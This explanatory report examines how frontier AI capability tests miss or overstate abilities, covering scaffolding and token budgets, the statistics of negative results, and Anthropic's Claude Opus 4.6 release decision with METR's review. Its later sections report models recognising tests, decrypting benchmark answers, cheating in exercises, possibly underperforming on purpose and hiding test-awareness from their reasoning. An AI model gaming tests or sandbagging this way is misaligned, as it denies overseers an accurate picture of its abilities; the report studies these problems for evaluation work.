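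On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best set-up than with its worst, while the difference for GPT-5.5 was about 6 points. The strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from the more structured set-ups on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolding.

The 28-point gap leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting those as failures halves it to 14 points. The simplest set-up also had different tools from the other two, so the gap reflects both the tools and how the scaffolding organised the work. Even 14 points could easily matter to a developer whose model is close to a threshold.

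### Attempts and computing budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model may read and write, which caps both the cost of a test and how long the model can work. Many tests also allow only one answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, has produced the best evidence on the capabilities that tests miss because of these limits.

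*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models with five runs at each task under two conditions, with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct. The table gives the average gain in percentage points from three changes: raising the token limit, letting the model submit further answers within a run, and splitting a fixed budget into ten separate runs.

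| Benchmark | Token limit: typical → raised | Gain from raising the limit | Gain from further answers | Gain from ten separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
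| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |

No single change helped on every test. On HealthBench, longer runs added almost nothing to the score, but ten separate runs added 28 points. A tester who had only raised the token limit would have wrongly concluded that the model could do no better. The FrontierMath figures are less certain than they look, because the team used only twelve of the benchmark's problems and the gain from a higher token limit varied widely between models.

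The last two columns also overstate what the models can do, because they count only a model's best answer, and some of the gain comes just from having more chances. A user who cannot tell which of ten answers is right will not get the full benefit. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each one was correct and 9.3 when it did not. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, but someone following a laboratory protocol may not, so these gains probably carry over better to cyberattacks than to biology.

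#### Cyberattacks

AISI has found large gaps between tested and actual capability in cybersecurity, where many of its tasks require a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests run with the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit per run rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so many attackers could afford more tokens than a typical test allows.

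A later AISI analysis, *More compute, more capability*, measured the gap in human working time. It estimated how long a cyber task could take a skilled person and still be completed by the best models 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. In one simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with fewer than 30 million tokens.

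Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Long tasks are also the most likely to matter for a dangerous-capability threshold, since a serious attack takes many steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found that performance kept rising as the models got more computing power, with no plateau observed.

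Newer models make better use of a large number of tokens, so a test with a fixed token limit may miss more of their capability with each generation. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that kept using its old limit would underestimate both how capable its latest model was and how fast its models were approaching the threshold.

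#### When a larger budget does not help

How much capability a test misses also depends on the token budget it started with, and a test with a large budget may miss little. AISI found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only 0.3 and 1.3 points on the same two benchmarks, but they started from the top of the range that published tests use, where most of the improvement had already happened.

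Extra spending can also fail to help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used completed runs to work out what the same model would have achieved if it had stopped at a lower budget. More money raised success on Cybench, a set of attack exercises, but did not meaningfully improve it on a set of exercises in investigating attacks. In the experiment on open-ended AI research, neither agent used all its computing resources. The expert reviewers mainly objected to the agents' choice of experiments and their judgement about data, and the researchers thought that extra time would have produced "a longer paper with the same central limitations". These cases show that a low score sometimes reflects a lack of ability.

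### Improvements after release

A developer tests a model over days or weeks, but users may spend years finding better ways to use it. Starace cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) that compared weaker and stronger elicitation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a benchmark of real software problems. The model solved 33% of the problems with weaker elicitation and 62.2% with stronger elicitation. A developer that used only the weaker elicitation would have missed nearly half of the benchmark problems the model could solve without retraining.

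AISI points out that falling prices have a similar effect, because a budget that few people can afford when a model comes out may become ordinary later. Better testing can't easily fix this, since the developer has to decide before the improvements exist. A margin of safety helps, but these experiments give no reliable rule for how large it should be. A 20-point margin would have covered the gap that McFadyen and colleagues found from larger budgets on FrontierMath, but not the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

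### Benchmarks that overstate ability

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks can overstate what a model can do as well as understate it. If a task is precise enough for a computer to mark, developers can train models on very similar tasks. Test questions also leak into training data, and real work is messier than an exercise with clear instructions. But a capable model may fail the same benchmark because a website's check for human users blocked it.

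Models can also find a test's answers. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases where Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of how well models find obscure information online, and decrypted the answers. Inflated scores on a dangerous-capability test would cause false alarms, which are safer than false negatives. But a developer with many false alarms would have a good excuse for discounting a high score.

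Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding a small number of long, realistic tasks, with people reading the logs and helping when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials, and it made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The trial cost about $1,000. Development used only $25 of tokens, and nearly all the rest was spent repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved the app.

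A single success like this shows that something is possible, which a benchmark average can hide. A single failure is much weaker evidence that it is impossible, because the agent might succeed on the next attempt. Open-world tests are therefore better for detecting a dangerous capability than for ruling one out, and they cannot easily replace a developer's threshold tests.

#### Old models in academic papers

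Another problem is that academic research often tests models that companies have already surpassed. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index that combines many benchmark results. Among the 12,668 papers they could place on the index, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

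That estimate may be too high. Most papers do not give a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 scored papers that gave one, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The reporting problem is easier to establish. Of the papers on reasoning models that they could read in full, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. About half of all abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

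The lag affects regulators and journalists who rely on the literature to judge what AI can do, but not a developer testing its own new model. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change. They do illustrate how small shortfalls might compound. If nine aspects of a test, such as tools and prompts, are each 95% as effective as they could be, and the losses multiply, the test captures 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of the model's ability. At 90% each, it captures 39%. In practice, a strength in one aspect can make up for a weakness in another, so these figures are not estimates of the usual gap.

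### Whether a gap hides a crossed threshold

None of these experiments showed that a model cleared by its developer exceeded the developer's threshold under stronger elicitation. AISI comes closest, with a hypothetical model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. It warns that such a shift "could cross capability thresholds relevant to risk assessments".

The gaps measured in these experiments cannot be used to correct another model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 fell about 20 points short of the threshold on Anthropic's compiler task. Adding the 28 points that Starace found would put it over the threshold, and adding the 0.3 points from SWE-Bench Pro would leave it below. Neither calculation is valid, because the score probably already included some of the possible gain. Anthropic had given Opus 4.5 tools and improved its prompts before measuring it.

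Testers therefore need to measure the gap for each model they test. AISI now tests models at several budgets and checks whether they have stopped solving new tasks as the budget grows. A model that stops improving well below the threshold provides much better evidence than one low score, and the extra runs are fairly cheap. But this evidence applies only to the kinds of elicitation the testers tried, as the HealthBench results show.

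### Models that recognise a test

A model's own behaviour can also distort its score. Many models now sometimes recognise that they are taking a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that the rate was 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for more recent experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful results.

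The increase seems to come partly from ordinary training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied OpenAI's o3 and newer models in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. OpenAI reports that this kind of reasoning became more common during training meant to improve the models' capabilities. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (December 2026) relayed a newer statement from the company that its recent models can often tell when they are being tested, though without a figure for how often.

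*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a Neo Research finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The finding covered Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

These rates may be too low when researchers count only what a model writes in its reasoning. A 2026 forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, argues that newer models increasingly recognise tests without writing it down. The post suggests that Anthropic may have contributed to this by accidentally training two models on their written reasoning, which could have taught them to make the reasoning look good.

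A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look good when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the description was correct.

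Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, may cheat less when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put it in an exercise that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the exercise was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

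These results are about how models tend to behave, so they matter most for tests of behaviour. Apollo Research cited strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. In a test of ability, recognising the test may not lower the score, because a model that is trying to do well will try just as hard. But Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests it could lower the score by accident if a model mistakes a hacking exercise for a test of its willingness to refuse. The model might then decline to attempt the exercise, and the tester could record this as a lack of skill.

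### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also recognise a test of its abilities and do badly on purpose, for example if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions or retraining. There is much less evidence for this than for evaluation awareness. A passage of the *International AI Safety Report*, quoted in Intelligibberish's *The Watchful Ones*, mentions only "a small number of studies" in which models recognised a test and misled evaluators about their capabilities or training objectives, and gives no rate that a developer could apply to a new model.

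Deliberate failure still deserves attention because the usual remedies, such as a larger budget or better tools, may do little for a model that is trying to fail. The rising scores in AISI's cyber tests suggest that those models were making a real effort, though some could still have been holding back. Further training may work better, since it can reward the model for completing the task. Testers can also compare dangerous tasks with harmless ones of similar difficulty and investigate if a model does much worse on the dangerous ones. They would have to use a helpful-only version of the model, because ordinary refusals produce the same pattern.

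## Statistical analysis: what a negative test result can rule out

Testers run each test a limited number of times, so they can miss a dangerous ability by chance even if their methods can draw out everything a model can do. Simple arithmetic shows how large this problem is. It can also show how much risk remains after a pass, but this requires knowing how often the test catches dangerous models, which is usually unknown.

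### What a run of failures excludes

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For n runs, this limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 14% for 20 runs. So, at 95% confidence, the test rules out a success rate of 20% but not one of 10%.

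Suppose the true success rate is 2%. The testers then have a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no successes in 20 runs, while an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper limit down to 2%, the testers would need 149 failures in a row. That many runs would be affordable for some computer tasks (about $1,500 per task at the average cost of AISI's longer cyber runs) but infeasible for laboratory trials with people.

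*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports an intermittent failure. A leading model caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task and completed it properly in the other 27. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and three runs would all miss it 60% of the time. The study measured accidental damage rather than dangerous capability, but the same arithmetic applies.

Many tests without a harmful answer can be strong evidence of a lower harm rate when the rates being compared are fairly high. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 prompts without a harmful answer favour a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1. The same result favours a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. Readers often can't do this calculation because public disclosures omit the numbers it requires. In a preliminary review of nine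 public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### When the runs are not independent

A model tends to get test questions written from the same template all right or all wrong, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 unrelated ones. The standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar questions and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 100 questions provide about as much information as 29 unrelated ones.

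A fault that affects every run is worse. If there is a 5% chance that the testers' tools are broken or that the model is deliberately holding back, the chance of a falsely clean record never falls much below 5%, however many runs they do.

The attacker's 87% chance of success also assumes that the attempts are independent. A 2% success rate might instead mean that 2% of attackers know a trick that always works and everyone else always fails. In that case, one attacker making 100 attempts has only a 2% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 100 separate attackers succeeds is still 87%.

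Dangerous tasks usually have several steps, so the risk depends on how much a failed attempt sets the model back. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test that Google DeepMind ran on two early Gemini models in 2024. DeepMind had divided a task into four milestones and run each model ten times from a prepared starting point before each milestone. Each model failed all 40 of its runs, and DeepMind put the chance of completing the whole task in a single trial below one in 2,700.

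Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at individual milestones a model could make before that record was no longer enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task was 1% or less. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, and 10 if it keeps its progress. The smaller number is probably more realistic for cyberattacks, because an intruder who has stolen a password still has it after the next step fails. Both numbers are based on the assumptions that the four milestones are the only route to the goal and that the prepared starting points are like the ones the model would reach by itself.

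Testers can learn more from a test with no failures by measuring how close each attempt came to producing a dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce dangerous chemical or biological instructions, even if it had not done so. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest prompts in a sample of 100 to 1,000 and used it to predict how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. This method improves on counting failures, but it works only if later prompts resemble the sample, and an attacker with a new technique will send prompts that don't.

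### How much a pass should change a belief

Calculating the probability that a model is dangerous requires Bayes' rule, which combines what people believed before the test with how often the test is right. An upper limit on the model's success rate is a different quantity and should not be read as that probability.

Suppose 20 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 70% of the dangerous ones and clears 90% of the safe ones. It clears 6 dangerous models and 72 safe ones, so 6 of the 78 models that pass, or 7.7%, are dangerous. A dangerous model passes 30% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, so a pass divides the odds of danger by three, from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 12.

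The table shows how the answer moves with the detection rate, for a test that always clears 90% of safe models.

| Dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after a pass, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 70% | 7.7% | 25% |
| 50% | 12% | 36% |
| 30% | 16% | 44% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the test flags safe and dangerous models equally often, so a pass gives no information about whether a model is dangerous. In every other row, a developer is right to worry less after a pass.

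Whether a pass justifies releasing the model depends on the stakes. Under the rule Kaur uses, a developer should release only if the odds of danger are no higher than the harm of an unnecessary delay divided by the harm of an unsafe release. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, the odds must be 1 to 100 or lower. If the chance of danger was 20% before testing, the test would have to catch at least 96.4% of dangerous models to meet that limit. A pass on the test that catches 70% is good enough only if an unsafe release is at most 12 times as bad as a delay, which is hard to believe when the danger is a biological weapon.

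The effect of testing also depends on what the developer would have done without the test, even when the test is equally accurate. If a developer would have released all of the same 100 models without safeguards, testing reduces the number of dangerous models it releases that way from 20 to 6. But if it would have put safeguards on all 100, and now leaves them off models that pass, the number of dangerous models released without safeguards rises from none to 6.

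All of this needs a detection rate. Testers could estimate one by running the test on a positive control, a model they already know has the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none report how often their tests catch them. For a danger that no model has yet posed, there may be no positive control to use. If the new model recognises the test and holds back but the control did not, the measured rate will be too high for the new model.

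A developer also can't assume that each additional pass lowers the risk. A second test as good as the 70% one would lower it from 7.7% to 2.7% if the two tests' mistakes were unrelated. But if both tests miss the same six models, the risk stays at 7.7%. The same problem arises when several developers rely on one test.

### Noticing a threshold late

Developers test a series of improving AI systems, so a test that misses a danger may only delay its discovery by one or two systems. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this delay. In their examples, danger is measured on a single scale from 0 to 10, and AI systems rise one unit per step. The testing effort at each level determines how readily testers notice that a system has reached it, which Bova and colleagues call test sensitivity. The testers' estimate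 of danger is the highest level they have detected. This estimate can be too low but never too high, because the model leaves out false alarms.

If sensitivity is k at every level, the chance that testers still have not noticed a crossing when systems are d units past the threshold is e^(−kd). With k = 0.5, that chance is 61% after one unit and 8% after five. The table compares a weaker testing programme with one that starts out four times as sensitive. The lag is measured in units of AI progress and covers only crossings that testers eventually notice.

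| Where the testing effort goes | Weaker: never notices | Weaker: lag | Stronger: never notices | Stronger: lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal at all levels, threshold at 5 | Just under 10% | 1.5 | Almost never | 0.5 |
| Collapses above 6, threshold at 5 | 40% | 1.27 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Collapses below the threshold | Over 80% | About 1 | Over 80% | About 1 |

When effort collapses, the weaker programme's average lag gets shorter because it never notices the crossings it would otherwise have noticed late. Anyone who judged the programme by its past delays would think it had improved. The bottom row also shows a problem for developers, which is that good tests for mild dangers do almost nothing to reveal a severe danger that nobody has built tests for.

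Bova and colleagues argue that competition produces this kind of collapse, because developers spend less on new tests as the rewards for being first to market grow. In their simulation, early funding keeps the estimates accurate for a while, but a large error then appears just past the threshold, after people have learned to trust the tests. They also warn that little evidence of danger could create "false security" and encourage faster progress.

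That last point is very close to risk compensation, but the model doesn't test it. Bova and colleagues assumed the fall in spending in their simulation, and only remarked that faster progress might follow. They also looked at real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research and concluded that sensitivity would be difficult to infer from them. The model is useful for working out what follows from a given testing effort, but its numbers are only illustrative.

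### The assumptions behind a rule-out

More test runs or more funding would not reduce some of the doubts about a negative result. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists ten assumptions that a developer makes when it treats a model's failure on tests as proof of safety. Three concern the model under test: that the threat model covers every route to harm, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that elicitation is full. These match conditions that Clymer and colleagues set for an inability argument. The other seven concern future models. The most important are that warning signs exist, that they appear before the dangerous ability, and that the gap is long enough for somebody to notice and stop.

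Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to halt development when a developer cannot justify these assumptions. They think some of the assumptions are defensible for misuse by people, because testers need only be better than attackers at finding what a model can do. They currently see no way to justify assuming full elicitation for an AI acting on its own, which might use methods that no human tester would think of. Their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), concludes that evaluations can establish a lower limit on ability but not an upper one.

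Two years of evidence supports some of the assumptions better than others. Experiments with larger budgets and better scaffolding have given strong reason to doubt the one about elicitation.

It is also doubtful that threat models are complete. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind held that to do so, the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation. The reviewers responded with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code it had deployed sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million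 computers. A model with permission to ship software could presumably cause similar damage on purpose.

Barrett and colleagues judged that Gemini's failures gave moderate support to the claim that it lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They had set out to find reasons why the model was unsafe. They put no numbers on these judgements because they thought any numbers would be too subjective. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that results on safe substitute tasks, or proxies, do not reliably predict real outcomes. It proposes that researchers check how well a proxy predicts results on similar tasks before they rely on it. Its example of a passing grade is an R² above 0.25, which is a low bar for a decision about weapons because the proxy has to explain only slightly more than a quarter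 of the variation.

A negative result can still rule out a dangerous capability when the test overstates ability, as METR has often seen software tasks do. The inference requires only that models rarely fail the proxy test when they could cause the harm itself.

The evidence on early warnings is mixed. According to Barnett and Thiergart, they can fail if a dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled test or with no warning sign at all. METR has found that AI agents improve fairly smoothly, which is evidence against sudden jumps. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress has sped up on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October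 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a gap that used to give a year's warning would give about six months.

### Failing an easy test by a wide margin

If a task is much easier than the dangerous one, and any dangerous model would almost certainly manage it, then repeated failure is strong evidence that a model can't do the dangerous task. Similarly, we can tell that a person who cannot do long division is not about to solve an open problem in number theory, without testing them on number theory. This is a good reply to the claim that tests can never set an upper limit on ability.

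METR used this argument for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated this model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. It then made a pessimistic assumption about how fast horizons were growing, allowed for OpenAI having had a similar model internally about two months earlier, and calculated a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay under 20 hours. Models at that level would still fail many day-long tasks, so METR considered them very unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on the internet against people trying to shut them down.

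This was a strong rule-out because METR looked for ways it could be wrong and found none that came near to closing the gap. The estimate rose to 3 hours 50 minutes when METR counted the model's cheating as success, and to 3 hours 28 minutes when it removed seven faulty tasks. Larger token budgets helped only modestly past a certain point, and two other scaffolds seemed to do worse.

The argument also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR could not independently check: that nobody had suppressed the model's relevant abilities or trained it to hide its reasoning, and that METR knew of any technique that would drastically improve its performance. METR had used a similar checklist for GPT-5, and *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. A wide margin protects against bad luck and modest under-elicitation,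 but not against a model that fails on purpose. To rule that out, the argument has to rely on the developer's word and the model's visible reasoning.

Easy tests have a drawback too, because many safe models can do the task and so fail. Suppose an easy test catches 95% of dangerous models but clears only 60% of safe ones. If 20 of 100 models are dangerous, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous, compared with 7.7% for the harder test. But 32 of the 80 safe models fail, and that number rises as models improve, until almost nothing passes. A developer then has to move to harder tests, where a pass is weaker evidence of safety.

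This happened quickly with time horizons. Going from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours takes just under three doublings, which is about 20 months at the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, or just under a year at the faster recent pace of one every four months. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly saturated the test. This estimate does not refute METR's worst case, which was for OpenAI's models, but a range that runs to 66 hours can't support a claim that a model's horizon is below 20 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research were still improving rapidly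 and getting harder to measure.

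## Published release decisions and outside reviews of them

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model could pass almost all of the company's tests of automated AI research. Anthropic still judged the model to be below its threshold, and it published the model's scores and most of its own reasoning, so outsiders can follow the decision. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published less about their comparable decisions in 2025.

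### Claude Opus 4.6

The threshold was still the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic stressed that a model would have to work competently for long periods to meet it, not just do most of a junior researcher's short tasks. Specialist teams tested versions of the model from several stages of training, including helpful-only versions, and counted the highest score any version achieved. An internal group then criticised their report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

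Anthropic mostly uses what it calls rule-out tests. A low score on one is evidence that the model is below the threshold, but a high score shows only that the test is no longer useful, because these tests are much easier than the real task. Anthropic also has some harder rule-in tests, which should show that a model has crossed the threshold. Even a high score on those doesn't settle the question, because the two executives weigh all the evidence together. No score can therefore fail a model on its own, although a low one can clear it. Once a model does well on all the easy tests, the decision depends on whatever other evidence the company has.

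The table gives the scores on five of the research tasks. For the forecasting task, the score is an error, so lower is better.

| Task | Threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Making low-level code run faster | 100 times | 190 times (427 with an experimental scaffold) |
| Making the training of a small language model faster | 4 times | 34 times |
| Building software that improves a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 |
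| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 in two variants |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version | 5.3 | 5.86 |

Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the low-level code 300 times faster. The model exceeded that speedup only with the experimental scaffold, which more than doubled the speedup achieved with the standard scaffold. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools were limiting the model's performance, the same problem found in the elicitation experiments. Anthropic planned to stop using the whole set of tasks.

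#### The survey

With the tests exhausted, Anthropic relied mainly on the judgment of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether three months of work on scaffolding and tools was more than 50% likely to turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the more alarming answers. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the published result, none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

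There were reasons to question the five answers. Several of these people had also given answers that seemed to contradict them, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic had also deliberately surveyed people other than its heaviest users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate. Respondents complained that the model lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it got new information, and lost track of large codebases. But several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job and needed better tools and more context. Respondents' median estimate was that the model had raised their own productivity by 100%.

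Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models could well cross it in the near future.

### METR's verdict on the survey

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the survey could not show that the dangerous ability was very unlikely, mainly because the lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely", defined as below 50%. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have reported the same result. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, had already objected that Anthropic needed to rule out having crossed the threshold, and that a 10% chance of having crossed it would be too high to do so.

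METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards low answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic then followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and an employee may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. METR rated this last problem as minor. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure.

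One of the five never said that the model was below the threshold. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant problem because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer the question directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the point from its updated review.

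Anthropic's argument also had a gap that better survey questions would not have fixed. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to replace a junior researcher posed little risk of automating research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation, for example by writing all the code and running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's published evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. This is reasonable evidence about the model but an awkward defence of the release, because the months of public use came afterwards and a developer cannot cite them when deciding whether to launch.

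### What the pass allowed Anthropic to do

If Anthropic had decided that Opus 4.6 was above the threshold for AI research, its policy would have required a security standard that the company already met. Anthropic was also already writing the report on sabotage risks that it had promised, which it published on 10 February, shortly after the launch. The pass therefore seems to have given Anthropic, at most, the freedom to publish the report after the model instead of before it.

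Mowshowitz quotes a stronger criticism from Peter Barnett, one of the two researchers who listed the assumptions behind a rule-out, who said that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt to development. That may be true of the spirit of the first policy, but the rules in force in February 2026 required much less.

The biology threshold mattered more, since crossing it would have required stronger safeguards. A model crossed it if it could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. The automated tests were no longer informative here either. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to exceed the rule-out level on all six tasks in a computational biology set. In a trial of creative biology, people using the model did about twice as well as people without it.

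Anthropic relied on expert judgement instead. The experts generally did not consider any single plan from that trial highly creative or likely to succeed. In a separate trial on making a virus, the model still made errors that would have ruined the protocol. Anthropic acknowledged "a substantial degree of uncertainty", partly because restricted access to information limited what it knew about the people who might attempt such a thing. Mowshowitz pointed out that some people would call doubled performance substantial help.

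Mowshowitz also found it suspicious that scores had risen on harmless biology tests but hardly at all on dangerous ones. Anthropic had looked for signs that the model was holding back by having another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests. A researcher then checked the ones it flagged. Anthropic reported no explicit cases but warned that a check like this could easily miss subtle underperformance that the tested model never mentioned in its reasoning.

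Despite all this, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6, but that its process for making such decisions was breaking down. METR's review supports both opinions. The decision was probably correct, but the published evidence for it was poor, and a company that reaches a correct decision this way has little reason to expect its next one to be correct too.

### OpenAI and the biological threshold

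In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that several of its tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability its framework rates as High. In April it released o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and classified it as below High.

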